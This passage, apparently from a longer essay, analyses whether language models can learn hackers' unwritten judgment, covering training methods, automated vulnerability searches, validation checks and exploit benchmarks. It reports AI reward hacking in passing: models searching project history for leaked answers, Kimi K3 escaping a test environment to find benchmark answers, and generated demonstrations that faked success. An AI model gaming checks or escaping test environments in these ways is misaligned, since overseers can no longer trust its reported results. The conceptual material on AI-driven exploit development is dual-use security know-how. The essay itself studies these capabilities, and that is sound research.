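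Suppose a model detects the missing letter count in the arcade game and the same mistake in a bank's payment form and a printer's menu. It may have memorised three separate examples, or it may have one mechanism that responds to missing counts wherever they occur. Its answers on these three programs would be the same either way, but an experimenter could find out which is true by disabling whatever the model uses to catch the mistake in the arcade game. A model with a shared mechanism would then miss the mistake in all three programs, while one that had memorised the examples would miss it only in the game.

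Budding relies on an experiment of this type by Meng and colleagues (2022), who edited a small part of a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model then answered differently worded questions as if the tower were there. For example, it wrote that people pass the Brandenburg Gate on their way to the tower. Its answers to unrelated questions mostly stayed the same.

Davies also required that all inputs of one kind share an identical internal feature, and concluded that neural networks, which include language models, fail this condition. For example, the word "coffee" produces slightly different activity in a network when it appears in "drinking coffee" and in "a cup of coffee". Budding loosens the condition, requiring only that a model place inputs with similar meanings close together, which steers them towards the same mechanism. This seems reasonable, since the shared mechanism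 is what Davies cared about. But the argument then depends heavily on whether nearby inputs share a mechanism, and Budding grants that the evidence for this is indirect.

The evidence is also narrow. Meng and colleagues tested only simple facts in early models. Some edits did not carry over to reworded questions, and some changed the answers to unrelated ones. Another team later found that editing other parts of the network worked about as well, so the method may not reveal where a model stores a fact.

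The Eiffel Tower example has a bigger limitation as evidence about hackers' instincts, which is that anyone can say where the tower is. Budding argues that a model can hold knowledge in an unstated form, but the example doesn't show that a model can acquire knowledge that people can't state. Researchers could run the same test on a model's sense of which code deserves a closer look, and a positive result would be much more relevant. They might then be able to describe the mechanism behind it. That would be harder with a human expert, because researchers can't switch off part of the expert's brain to see which hunches disappear.

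### Regularities in code and its repairs

A model could learn unwritten judgment in four ways. It can pick up patterns in code and its fixes, carry over skill from ordinary programming, imitate recorded attempts, or practise with a verifier that rewards success.

Programmers often write little about a repair. The arcade game's author might fix the high-score table by adding one line and the note "fix crash". But to predict the repaired version from the old one, a model has to detect what the old one lacked. Across thousands of similar repairs, the names and the order of the code differ, but the old version always lacks the count. A model that responds to the missing count will make fewer prediction errors, and training will strengthen that response. The former programmers in Happe and Cito's study, who looked for mistakes they used to make, probably learned the same kind of regularity from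 far fewer examples.

Training can also strengthen a model's response to the wrong pattern. Budding describes an image classifier that seemed to recognise horses but was responding to a watermark that appeared on every horse picture in its training set. Similarly, CTF programs always contain a flaw and often look alike, so a model might learn to treat their style as a sign of a flaw and then do badly on a bank's software.

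Like write-ups, repairs show only the flaws that somebody found. An unnoticed flaw appears in the training data as ordinary code, which may teach the model that such code is fine. If human testers have neglected some kinds of program, a model that learns from their repairs could neglect them too.

### Skill from ordinary programming

Much of a hacker's work requires ordinary programming skills, such as predicting what a piece of code will do or working out why a test failed. A company that trains a model to write and debug software may therefore make the model better at hacking without meaning to.

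Some of the best evidence for this came in October, when the Chinese AI company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that anyone can download. To limit misuse, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained with the material solved 90.5%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

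About 48 of the 57 points that Moonshot could have gained over K3 did not depend on the removed material. But removing it doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%.

K3.1 Pro has the same 2.8 trillion parameters, or internal numbers, as K3, according to Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026). Moonshot also did not repeat pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text. The cut must therefore have affected only the later stages. K3.1 Pro presumably still has whatever K3 learned about hacking from its pretraining text, so the comparison can't show that a model could learn to hack without reading about it.

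Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, writes that the new model differs from K3 mainly in its later training, which included substantially more reinforcement learning, spread across hundreds of kinds of task. K3 had already been through the same pretraining, so much of the gain probably came from practice at other work, which taught the model to use what it knew. Mattei and colleagues' beginners often failed to use facts they knew, and they had not had any such practice.

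Another possible explanation is that Moonshot removed material about attacks but kept plenty about finding and repairing flaws for defence. It may also have replaced the removed material with other training, and Constantin's figures don't show whether the two versions received the same amount of training overall. K3's low score could also partly reflect refusals, which can be frequent. In Chen and colleagues' early tests, GPT-5 refused more than 82% of requests for exploits.

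K3 is also a reason to doubt that hacking skill follows automatically from general ability. K3 was a strong model overall, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported a large gap in exploit development. The article linked this gap to an accusation by the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, that Moonshot had trained K3 on the outputs of Fable, an Anthropic model. If Fable refused to help with hacking, its outputs would have contained few examples for K3 to copy. The accusation may be wrong, and the size of the gap is uncertain. NIST, the US standards agency, estimated K3's hacking skill from a single set of 41 tasks, so it gave that estimate a wider margin of error than its estimates for other models.

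In the Cyber-Zero study, Zhuo and colleagues found that training much smaller models on software engineering made them worse at hacking. A 32-billion-parameter model specialised in software tasks solved 41 of 323 contest challenges, while a general model from the same family solved 75. A smaller specialist solved none. It could not follow the instructions properly, apparently because its training had fitted it too closely to software tasks. Moonshot's training covered a far wider range of work, which may be why its model's skill carried over to hacking and the smaller models' skill did not.

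### Imitating recorded attempts

A trajectory shows more of a hacker's judgment than a write-up does because it records every step, including the ones that failed. Developers train a model on it by having the model predict each action from the record up to that point. If good hackers usually abandon an approach after two odd errors, the model can learn to do the same, even though nothing in the record explains why.

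Recordings of experts are scarce, and the IARPA project covered only five people. In the Cyber-Zero study, Zhuo and colleagues therefore tried to reconstruct the missing steps from 6,188 write-ups. Attempts that a model wrote in a single pass tended to include too little trial and error, so they used two models. One played the contestant and saw only the challenge. The other played the computer, making up a reply to each command, and could read the write-up. If the contestant kept making mistakes or took an unproductive direction, the second model could add a small hint to its reply. Without hints, the contestant struggled to solve anything. Because a model played the contestant, the dead ends in these records are simulated rather than recorded from experts.

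In the CTF-Dojo study, the same team used replies from working software. Models attempted 658 contest challenges, some of them with a matching write-up as a hint. Across six models, the hints raised the average number of solved challenges from 168 to 217. Zhuo and colleagues then deleted the hints from the records, checked a sample for any trace of them, and trained a model on successful attempts.

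In some of these records, an agent goes to the right place because it is following a write-up. Once the hints are deleted, the record shows only that the agent went there. A model trained on it may learn to act on advice it has never read, much as Dreyfus's expert driver keeps the skill after the rules are gone.

The team trained the same model on each set of records, then tested it on contests it had not trained on. The table shows how many challenges it solved.

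| Contest level | Challenges | Before training | After 9,464 simulated attempts | After 486 real attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 91 | 60 | 75 | 76 |
| University | 192 | 9 | 26 | 20 |
| Professional | 40 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 323 | 71 | 108 | 103 |

The difference between 108 and 103 could be chance, so the 486 real attempts may have taught the model as much as the 9,464 simulated ones. This suggests that replies from a real system are valuable, although the two sets of records also came from different challenges. DeepSeek-V3, which produced the simulated attempts and some of the real ones, solved 98 challenges, slightly fewer than either total. That gap could also be chance, but a model trained this way can in principle outperform its teacher, because it copies only the teacher's successes, including those that needed a hint.

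Variety seems to have helped. When Zhuo and colleagues trained a mid-sized model on only a tenth of the challenges in the Cyber-Zero study, it did slightly worse on the high-school contest than before training. Training on all of them raised its score from 60% to 74%. Using three simulated attempts per write-up instead of one also helped, probably because a single attempt misses some of the points where a contestant has to make a choice. This loosely fits Votipka and colleagues' finding about the variety of hackers' experience, although the larger training sets contained more examples as well as more varied ones.

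Training only on successes leaves out attempts that the player should have abandoned, although the records do include wrong turns within attempts that eventually worked. Both studies also used models from 2025 that are weak by current standards, so the improvements are more interesting than the scores.

Chen and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on finished exploits for known flaws instead of on recorded attempts. Before training, they discarded poor samples of public exploit code and had a language model refine the rest. Training improved the quality of the model's drafts by more than 42.5%, and with a simple method for rejecting weak drafts, the model rivalled some commercial ones. But a language model graded the drafts against eight criteria, and a draft can look right and still fail when run. Finished exploits also don't show the leads their authors dropped, so this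 study is better evidence that models can learn written knowledge than that they can learn instinct.

The most detailed records of skilled hacking may soon come from the strongest models, which write out their reasoning as they work. Other models could learn from these records through distillation, which means training one model on another's output. In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described protecting these reasoning traces as important for cyber safety. Zhuo and colleagues had already avoided using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as teachers in the CTF-Dojo study because of restrictions on this use. Secrecy and contracts could therefore keep the best records private, as they do with many human hackers' methods.

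### Practice with a verifier

With reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts and doesn't need anyone else's recordings.

Suppose that an agent has time to follow one lead in each attempt on the arcade game. The initials screen leads to a usable flaw 20% of the time, and the flickering screen 2% of the time. The model has a score for each lead, a for the initials and b for the flicker, and it chooses the initials with probability

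P = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Both scores start at zero, so P is 50%. In 100 attempts, the model can expect to try each lead 50 times, and to succeed ten times with the initials and once with the flicker. A standard method called policy gradient raises the score of a choice that led to success and lowers the other score. When the two choices are equally likely, each success counts for half a unit. Ten successes favour the initials and one favours the flicker, which leaves a net 4.5 units, or 0.045 per attempt. The developer multiplies this by a step size, here 10, so that a rises to 0.45 and b falls to −0.45. The new probability is

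P = 1 / (1 + e⁻⁰·⁹) ≈ 71%

A second step raises it to about 84% and a third to about 89%. By then, the model's expected success rate is about 18%, up from 11% at the start.

Nobody has told the model that a screen where strangers can enter text deserves suspicion, and the model hasn't stated that rule either. Its preference is just the difference between two numbers. A language model trained this way could give a plausible reason for its choice if asked, but the reason need not match what happened in training. The experts in Wilson's interviews may have been in the same position.

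The method also uses information that the 300 write-ups about slow responses leave out. Nobody publishes the 49 attempts in which pursuing the flicker found nothing, but those failures lower the flicker's score because it led to only one success in 50 tries.

In a real model, the scores depend on billions of shared parameters, so a change that favours the initials screen also affects what the model does in other programs. Ideally, the model comes to favour any place where strangers can enter text, but it may instead learn to prefer whichever lead appears first. In the CTF-Dojo study, Zhuo and colleagues tried to prevent such mistakes by randomly changing details like file locations between attempts.

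Practice has little effect on leads that the model almost never tries. If it had started by choosing the initials screen once in 1,000 attempts, the same step would have raised that to only about 1.004 in 1,000. Reading and imitation can therefore still matter when most of the improvement comes from practice, because they affect what a model tries when practice begins.

Models can also learn habits that their trainers didn't want. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading models hard programming problems that they had not seen before, in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model tried to find the answer anyway, for example by searching the project's history for the official repair. Most of these searches happened on the hardest problems. In August, Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment and looked for a benchmark's answers online, according to Constantin.

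Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut during reinforcement learning, in environments where the answer did leak. This is an inference, because Gui studied the finished models and not their training, but it fits how reinforcement learning works. If Gui is right, the models learned a skill that nobody taught them and no instructions described, which is what the sceptics doubt they can do with hacking.

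A model that gets through its training by finding leaked answers gets little practice at finding flaws, and checking only the final answer doesn't show which of the two the model found. A penetration tester might still call looking for a leaked answer good instinct, because it is much like trying the passcode from an arcade machine's manual, and the arcade's owner would want to know if that passcode worked.

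Z.ai tried to close such loopholes when it trained GLM-5.3. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company used agents to build many of the training environments and other agents to grade the model's work. A grader's verdict counted only if the grader had accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. Z.ai later delayed releasing the model's weights because of the cybersecurity risk, so the training evidently didn't hold back its hacking skill. Graders like these are easiest to build for tasks with a known solution. A decision not to read a page would be much harder to grade, because somebody would first have to establish that the page contained nothing worth finding.

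## Whether search with an automatic check can replace intuition

Carlini thinks that models can do without intuition because an agent that can read every page doesn't have to decide which ones to skip. Whether he is right depends on how reliably an automatic check identifies the attempts that worked, and on whether the agents really read everything without choosing where to look.

### Carlini's procedure and the 500 flaws

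Carlini's file-by-file search, as *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* describes it, runs Claude Code once for every source file. Each run starts with its assigned file, looks for an exploitable flaw anywhere in the project, and writes a report. A fresh run then tries to verify the report. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes much the same loop, based on a talk by Carlini. He said in the talk that the Linux kernel had several memory flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network, and that he had never found a flaw of this kind before but had found "a bunch" with the models.

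Ptacek's essay credits Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, with 500 validated high-severity flaws. Carlini told Security Cryptography Whatever that most of them came from an older project built on OSS-Fuzz, a service that constantly fuzzes open-source software, rather than from the procedure the essay introduces next. OSS-Fuzz relies on small programs that feed test data into the software being tested. Carlini's team replaced the fuzzer with the model and had it look for data that would make the software misuse its memory. A tool called AddressSanitizer stops a program when it detects such misuse, so nobody had to rely on the model's own report of success.

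Anthropic's announcement confirms the number but describes a larger role for people. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues explain that they concentrated on memory flaws because these are relatively easy to validate. Many crashes are harmless, so the team had Claude criticise its findings, remove duplicates and rank the rest. Anthropic's security researchers then validated each flaw in the initial round and wrote the repairs by hand, and outside researchers joined them as the number of findings grew. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) also reported that people validated every flaw. The 500 are therefore well supported, but the search depended on people to check its results. The announcement doesn't report how many candidates they rejected.

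Ptacek's success rate of "almost 100%" is harder to confirm. The perfect record that Carlini described on the podcast was for Firefox, where AddressSanitizer had already confirmed every crash. Mozilla accepted all of the reports as bugs (Carlini remembered sending 122, but Anthropic's written accounts give 112). On programs without such a tool, he used the second run to filter the reports and then checked the most serious ones himself, because he was "still very paranoid" that the model would lie to him. The second run may be nearly as good as AddressSanitizer, but neither Ptacek nor Carlini says how many reports that impression is based on.

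A bug isn't always a security flaw. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. AddressSanitizer could confirm that a crash was real, but Mozilla's staff had to judge whether it mattered.

### What repeated attempts can achieve

If each attempt has a chance p of finding a flaw, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

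1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An agent with a 2% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in 200 attempts about 98% of the time. An expert whose instincts give a 20% chance per attempt, but who has time for only five attempts, will succeed less often, about 67% of the time.

Real searches have had roughly this success rate. Ben Asher and colleagues scanned nearly 6,000 Firefox files to get their 112 reports, which is about one report for every 54 files and one vulnerability for every 270 or so. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about 1,000 runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, including a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance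 which run it would be.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that attempts are independent. Carlini said that a model does roughly the same thing each time it gets the same request, which is why he varies the starting file. That reduces repetition, but it doesn't help when the model lacks the knowledge it needs. Suppose a model has a 4% chance per attempt on half of all programs and no chance on the rest, because it doesn't understand the kind of flaw they contain. The average chance is still 2%, but 200 attempts will now succeed on nearly all of the first half and none of the second, which is about 50% overall. Another 2,000 attempts won't raise that figure.

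An internal Anthropic test shows how much the model matters when the amount of search stays the same. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points in open-source projects and graded the worst crash on five levels. Opus 4.6 got no further than the third level, which it reached only once. Mythos Preview reached the highest level, complete control of the program, on ten programs. A model with almost no chance of a complete takeover gains little from more runs. Mythos Preview also had limits. Several thousand scans of the Linux kernel turned up many memory flaws that an attacker could reach over a network, but the model couldn't build a working exploit for any of them.

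Carlini's scripts open every file, but no search can try every input. One of the 500 flaws was in CGIF, a library for GIF images whose code relied on compression always making data smaller. It nearly always does, so a fuzzer could have executed every line of the library without trying data that grows when compressed. Claude found the flaw because it understood how the compression method works and could construct such data.

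### What an imperfect check lets through

A large search also produces many mistakes. Suppose that agents submit 10,000 candidate flaws, of which 50 are real, and that a check passes every real flaw but also 1% of the false ones. A person would then receive about 100 false reports along with the 50 real ones, so two out of three would be wrong. For nine out of ten reports to be real, the check could pass only about one in 1,800 false candidates.

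Two obvious ways to improve search with an automatic check are to add another check and to discard the least promising candidates beforehand.

| Method | Real flaws passed | False reports passed | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 50 | About 100 | 33% |
| Two checks with independent errors | 50 | About 1 | 98% |
| Keep the 1,000 most promising candidates, including 45 real flaws, then one check | 45 | About 10 | 82% |

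The second check looks like the better choice, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If a model misclassifies a harmless pattern as dangerous, a second copy may well make the same mistake. Good judgment about where flaws are likely to be therefore remains useful even when searching takes no time or compute, because it gives the check fewer chances to fail.

Carlini's second run catches one kind of mistake that the first can't. He said the most common failure starts when a model adds code early in a session so that it can log in while testing. Hours later, after condensing its notes several times, the model finds that code and reports it as a flaw. The second run rejects the report because it works on a clean copy of the program, without the added code.

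Even AddressSanitizer can mislead people about what it has confirmed. Some of the OSS-Fuzz programs that fed test data to the target software had bugs of their own, and the model kept finding those. Other crashes were real but could never happen in normal use.

In 2026, the security company Forescout ran RAPTOR, a framework for AI security research, on OpenNDS, which runs the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks. Conventional scanners and agents produced 72 alerts, and RAPTOR dismissed 66 of them by reasoning about the code. Another agent tried to trigger the remaining six on a running copy and dismissed four more, which left two real, previously unknown flaws. Running the program therefore caught errors that reading the code had missed. Forescout doesn't report whether any of the 70 dismissed alerts were real. RAPTOR also missed a serious flaw that a single agent had found from a plain request,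 because RAPTOR's scanners can't follow data that passes between two programming languages.

### Attempts that pass without working

*PoC-Gym* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on weak checks. The study gave three models from 2025 the descriptions and source code of 20 known flaws in Java software and asked for a small program that demonstrates each one. The program had to run without errors and print a success message, which it was supposed to do only after confirming that the attack had worked. In most runs, the program also had to reach a line of the target that an analysis tool had marked as suspicious.

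Of 338 runs, 116 passed the automatic check. Gezgin and colleagues then recorded which parts of the target each demonstration had executed and compared them with the known location of the flaw. Only 65 of the 116 had reached that location, so 44% of the apparent successes were false.

Some of the failures look like cheating. Several demonstrations already contained the result they were supposed to produce. Others included their own copy of the faulty code and attacked that. One printed a success message whatever happened, and another used a feature as its makers intended and counted the ordinary result as an attack. The models may not have meant to deceive anyone, because their task was to produce a message and they could do that without a real attack.

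A smaller share of passes were false when the check also required reaching a suspicious line of code. The share fell from 58% (30 of 52 passes, in 60 runs) to 33% (21 of 64 passes, in 278 runs). The stricter check may not explain the whole drop, because models in those runs also received a suggested route through the code. Reaching the right place also doesn't prove that a demonstration triggered the flaw, so the true number of successes may be lower than the 65 counted across both sets of runs. The study covers only 20 flaws, and stronger models may make fewer such mistakes or make them harder to detect.

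An automatic check can also confirm that an attack succeeded without showing which flaw the model used. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 known flaws in which a model has to retrieve a secret that only a successful attacker could read. Mythos Preview retrieved 226 secrets but used the intended flaw for only 157 of them. The difference wouldn't matter to an attacker, but a researcher who counted every retrieved secret as an exploit of the intended flaw would overestimate the model's success by 44%. OpenAI's reviewers found the same problem in an early run of their Linux experiment.

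One remedy is to repeat the attack on a repaired copy of the program. If it still works, it didn't depend on the flaw. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) uses this comparison to separate demonstrations that only run and print a message from ones that reproduce the flaw. The test takes little effort and is hard to pass with a fake exploit, but it requires a repaired copy, which doesn't yet exist for a zero-day.

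For unknown flaws, *Antiproof* (2026) proposes that an expert review one test for each thing an attacker might gain, such as running commands on a server. The system can then apply that test to any number of candidates. This is a sensible division of labour, but it still requires expert judgment, because somebody has to decide beforehand what counts as a break-in. In the arcade example, that person needs to know that a refund worth ten extra tickets is a loss.

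Automatic checks help search least with logic flaws, because these flaws don't crash the program. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they lose their nearly perfect validation in such cases. Models can still find these flaws, and Mythos Preview found some that let a stranger log in without a password.

Carlini also had no crash to rely on when he searched web software for other kinds of flaws. Without being told what kind to look for, Opus 4.6 found that an attacker could insert commands into a database query in Ghost, a popular publishing system, and take over the administrator's account. According to Carlini, Ghost had never had a critical flaw before. He trusted the second run only to narrow the list of reports like this one, and he reproduced the attack himself before telling anyone.

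### Heelan's experiment

Exploit development is better suited to automatic checking, because an exploit either gives the attacker a forbidden ability or it doesn't. In January 2026, the security researcher Heelan described a test of this in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*. The target was QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. Heelan had recently used an agent to find a zero-day in it, so the models being tested couldn't have read an exploit for that flaw.

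Heelan built agents on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and gave them six scenarios, each with a different combination of defences, restrictions and goals. An automatic check tested for an effect that QuickJS can't produce in normal operation, which is much harder to fake than a printed message. The agents wrote over 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four.

Each agent had ten runs, normally limited to 30 million tokens each, or about $30 with Opus 4.5. Most scenarios took less than an hour. The hardest took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and 50 million tokens, which cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the other agents running at the same time. Heelan found that money ran out before the models' results stopped improving, and concluded that the supply of tokens may soon limit a group more than the number of hackers it employs. This conclusion applies best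 to work that an agent can finish offline before touching a real target.

In exploit development, search seems to amplify good judgment rather than replace it. Suppose that an exploit requires ten decisions with ten options each, and nothing shows whether they were right until the end. An agent that chooses at random will succeed on average once in ten billion runs. One that is right 80% of the time at each decision will succeed in about 11% of runs, and has a 68% chance of at least one success in ten. Repetition helps only because the individual decisions are already good. Heelan also says that a model needs a basic ability to react to information and make sensible decisions before extra tokens help.

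The exploits got past the defences through known gaps, as human developers' exploits usually do, though the combinations were new. Heelan had never seen GPT-5.2's approach to the hardest scenario and couldn't find it online, but suspected that contest players and professionals might know it and that it was "just not written down anywhere". If so, the agent found a piece of unwritten expertise without contact with the people who had it. A laser builder in Collins's study could not have done that, but also had no way to try millions of adjustments overnight and have each one checked automatically.

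### From a small interpreter to browsers

QuickJS is at least ten times simpler than the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, as Heelan pointed out. Heelan asked AI companies to use a very large number of tokens on targets as complex as those browser engines and publish how many exploits their models produced, even if there were none.

Anthropic published results for both browsers, Firefox and Chrome. In March, Ben Asher and colleagues reported that Opus 4.6 had turned Firefox flaws into working exploits in two of several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total. Both exploits worked only with the browser's sandbox removed. In April, Carlini and colleagues repeated the test with Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits. In May, Cheng and colleagues reported results from ExploitBench, a set of 41 patched flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, tested with the engine's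 own sandbox switched on. Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine's process, roughly equivalent to controlling one browser tab, for 21 of the flaws. The only other model to gain full control did so for two flaws, using a proprietary harness.

So Heelan's main caveat held for about four months. But ExploitBench gives the model each flaw along with its patch, which Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, call a roadmap to the bug. Its scores therefore measure skill at exploitation, not where a model would have looked by itself. The nearest comparison for finding flaws comes from Firefox, where Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks early in the year and Anthropic credited Mythos Preview with finding 271 in the spring, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Turns N-Days Into N-Hours With Rapid Exploit Creation*. The two searches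 may have differed in size as well as in the model used.

Forescout gave language models the same four tasks a year apart, which makes the pace of change easier to see. Two involved finding a flaw in a short piece of code, and two involved exploiting a small program from a hacking game. Forescout tested about 50 models in early 2025, including small free ones and some advertised on criminal forums, and eight strong ones in 2026.

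| Task | Failed in 2025 | Failed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Find an overflow | 48% | None of 8 |
| Find a faulty memory reference | 55% | None of 8 |
| Write a simple exploit | 66% | 4 of 8 |
| Write a harder exploit | 93% | 6 of 8 |

The table understates progress because a researcher guided the models through the exploits in 2025, while the agents worked alone in 2026. It also overstates progress because the 2026 test didn't include the weakest kinds of model. One of the 2026 failures was an OpenAI model refusing the task, which isn't evidence that it couldn't do it. Google's newer model failed the harder exploit, although its predecessor had passed. Forescout suggests that the newer model needed the small corrections a researcher had provided before, because it sometimes got caught up in fixing a mistyped command and abandoned a good plan.

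The short exercises hardly required a sense of where to look, since each piece of code was only about 350 lines long. Forescout therefore gave the eight models an old version of OpenNDS and asked for a critical flaw that would let an attacker run code on the device. Its analysts had already found such flaws by hand and removed some of the easier ones before the test. Each model had five runs, and only five of the 40 succeeded, three of them with Opus 4.6, while 28 ended in false reports. Kimi K2.5, which had written both exploits in the short exercises, made a false report in all five runs.

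That is a poor record for models without a dedicated checking stage, and it fits the arithmetic of large searches. But one of Opus 4.6's successes was the flaw that RAPTOR's scanners couldn't follow and Forescout's analysts had missed. A model with a fairly high error rate can still find flaws that experts overlook, as long as a person or program sorts its reports.

### Whether models know where to look

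Anthropic's agents prioritize some files over others rather than searching at random. When Carlini examined publishing systems such as Ghost, he first had a model rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain something interesting, and he discarded the 1s and 2s. For Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues used the same scale to decide the order of the search. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that handles logins or processes raw data from the internet may get a 5.

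These criteria resemble the cues that Happe and Cito's testers described. Anyone can write them down, but applying them to thousands of unfamiliar files takes more than the written rule, and the model does it without further instruction. Carlini's claim that models can do without intuition is therefore a little misleading. His procedure uses something like a rough version of an expert's first impression, and compensates by having the model read far more files than an expert could.

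Individual cases show more refined choices. When Claude searched Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF files, fuzzing and reading the code both failed. It then found an earlier security fix in the project's history and looked for other places where the programmers had made the same mistake. In OpenSC, which handles smart cards, it searched for commands that programmers often misuse and settled on a line that fuzzers had rarely reached. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues say that Claude could tell which code was interesting instead of giving every line equal effort. A human researcher might well have made the same choices. But these are showcase examples from more than 500 findings, and nobody has published how often similar choices failed.

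Caleb Gross, who used to conduct cyber operations for the US government, has built a tool to replace an expert's instinct for where to look. In an October 2025 talk, Gross argued that security researchers usually know what to do with a flaw but struggle to choose which of many things to examine. They depend on experts who follow the "code smell", and there are too few of them for the amount of software.

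When a model scores each item separately, too many end up near the top of the scale. Human scoring has the same problem; more than 200 published flaws had received the maximum severity score of 10 that year. Comparing every item with every other is impractical, since 1,500 items form over 1.1 million pairs. Gross's tool, Raink, shuffles the list, divides it into groups of about ten and has a model put each group in order. One such round on 1,500 items takes 150 requests. Raink repeats this with new groups, keeps the items that consistently rise to the top and ranks those again.

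Gross tried Raink on an update for a SonicWall firewall that had changed about 1,500 functions. SonicWall's notice described the repaired flaw only vaguely, as a problem in how the device checks logins. Finding the relevant function by hand could have taken hours or days. Raink ranked the functions by how well they matched the notice, and Gross reports that this worked very well. Gross could compare the ranking with a right answer, though only one, and the notice provided a hint that a search for unknown flaws would lack.

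Gross also ranked about 2,700 popular software projects and about 3,000 parts of the Linux kernel as targets for research. The results looked sensible. Linux came first among the projects, and the kernel ranking favoured parts that handle network data or separate one user from another. But Gross judged the rankings by whether they matched what an expert would want to see, and adjusted the request when they didn't. Raink therefore imitates expert taste well, but this doesn't show that the taste is right. One of the highly ranked parts had attracted a lot of research in the previous year, so the model may have been repeating its reputation. If Ptacek is right that many flaws survive through neglect, a ranking that favours famous targets could lead researchers away from those flaws.

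A wrong ranking matters because reading every file still costs money. The OpenBSD runs cost up to $20 each on average, so one run on each of 6,000 files would cost up to $120,000. A model that could safely skip half the files would save up to $60,000 and produce fewer false reports. Anthropic could test this by also running its agents on the files rated 1 and 2, with the same effort per file, and publishing how many real flaws they find.

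## Whether models can reach techniques that were never published

However long an agent searches, it can test only the ideas it comes up with. One of the veterans Ptacek consulted suspected that these would be variations on published techniques, and *Vulnerability Research Isn’t Cooked; It’s Burned Beyond Recognition* largely agrees.

The suspicion is hard to test, because a model that produces an obscure technique may have been trained on a description of it. A fair test needs an expert who has kept a technique private and is willing to see whether a model can produce it. James Kettle, director of research at PortSwigger, which makes tools for testing websites, had such a technique. NCC Group had also used his 2025 attacks as its example of something no company could have trained a model on in advance.

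### An exam with an unpublished answer

In *Can AI do novel security research?*, Kettle (2026) asked models to invent a measurement technique that he had devised and tried out but never published. The technique helps someone testing a website from outside. Large sites often have a front-end server that receives visitors' requests and a back-end server that answers them. The front-end may rewrite a request before passing it on, and the tester can't see the rewritten version.

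Kettle's technique relies on servers rejecting anything over a certain length. Suppose the arcade's attendant copies out visitors' notes and passes the copies to an office, which rejects any copy longer than 100 characters. A visitor finds that a note of 100 ordinary letters gets through and one of 101 doesn't. When the note contains one "&", the limit drops to 98. The visitor can infer, without seeing a copy, that the attendant is adding two characters, probably by writing "and" instead of "&".

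Kettle put the problem to the models in several ways.

| What Kettle asked | Models | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| How to detect that a front-end server is changing its input | The best from OpenAI and Anthropic at the time | 0% |
| How to detect one type of change, with an easy answer ruled out | The same | 5% |
| The narrower question, with a related technique as inspiration | The same | 0% |
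| The narrower question, with the same inspiration | GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model | 30% |

The inspiration was the trick from which Kettle had developed the technique. Two years earlier, he had tested whether a server was trying to connect to an address he gave it by comparing its response times for a name of the maximum permitted length and a name one character longer. He later reused the idea that a length limit can be used to measure something, while the models reused the timing.

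Kettle calls this over-anchoring. A model stays so close to its prompt that an example meant to broaden its ideas can narrow them. PentesterLab also singled out the observation that more context can make a model less creative. When devansh advised telling a model which assumptions matter and what has gone wrong before, the aim was to find flaws in a particular program. Staying close to past mistakes is often useful for that, but much less so when the aim is to find something unlike them.

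### How much the percentages can bear

Kettle doesn't say how many times he asked each question or exactly what counted as a success. To get a rate of 5%, he must have asked the narrower question about 20 times or more. If he asked each version 20 times, 5% was one success. A model with a true success rate of 5% would fail all 20 attempts 36% of the time, so the drop to 0% could easily be chance. His description of what the models did with the inspiration is better evidence of over-anchoring than the drop.

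The later rise to 30% would be six successes in 20, which is probably too many to be chance. The cause is less clear, because Kettle reports no result for GPT-5.6 Sol without the inspiration. The newer model may have made better use of the inspiration, or it might have done just as well without it.

The test also relies on one technique, which could be unusually easy or hard to invent, and on one judge, who knew what answer he was hoping for. Kettle had never published the technique, but someone else might have described a similar one.

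The successful prompts also contained some of Kettle's own judgment. He already knew the solution, and he narrowed the question after reading the models' failed answers. He also gave the models, as inspiration, the one old trick that had led him to the new technique, so they didn't have to pick it from the thousands they had read about. Much of an expert's skill may lie in that choice. The test measured whether a model could take the last step from a good starting point.

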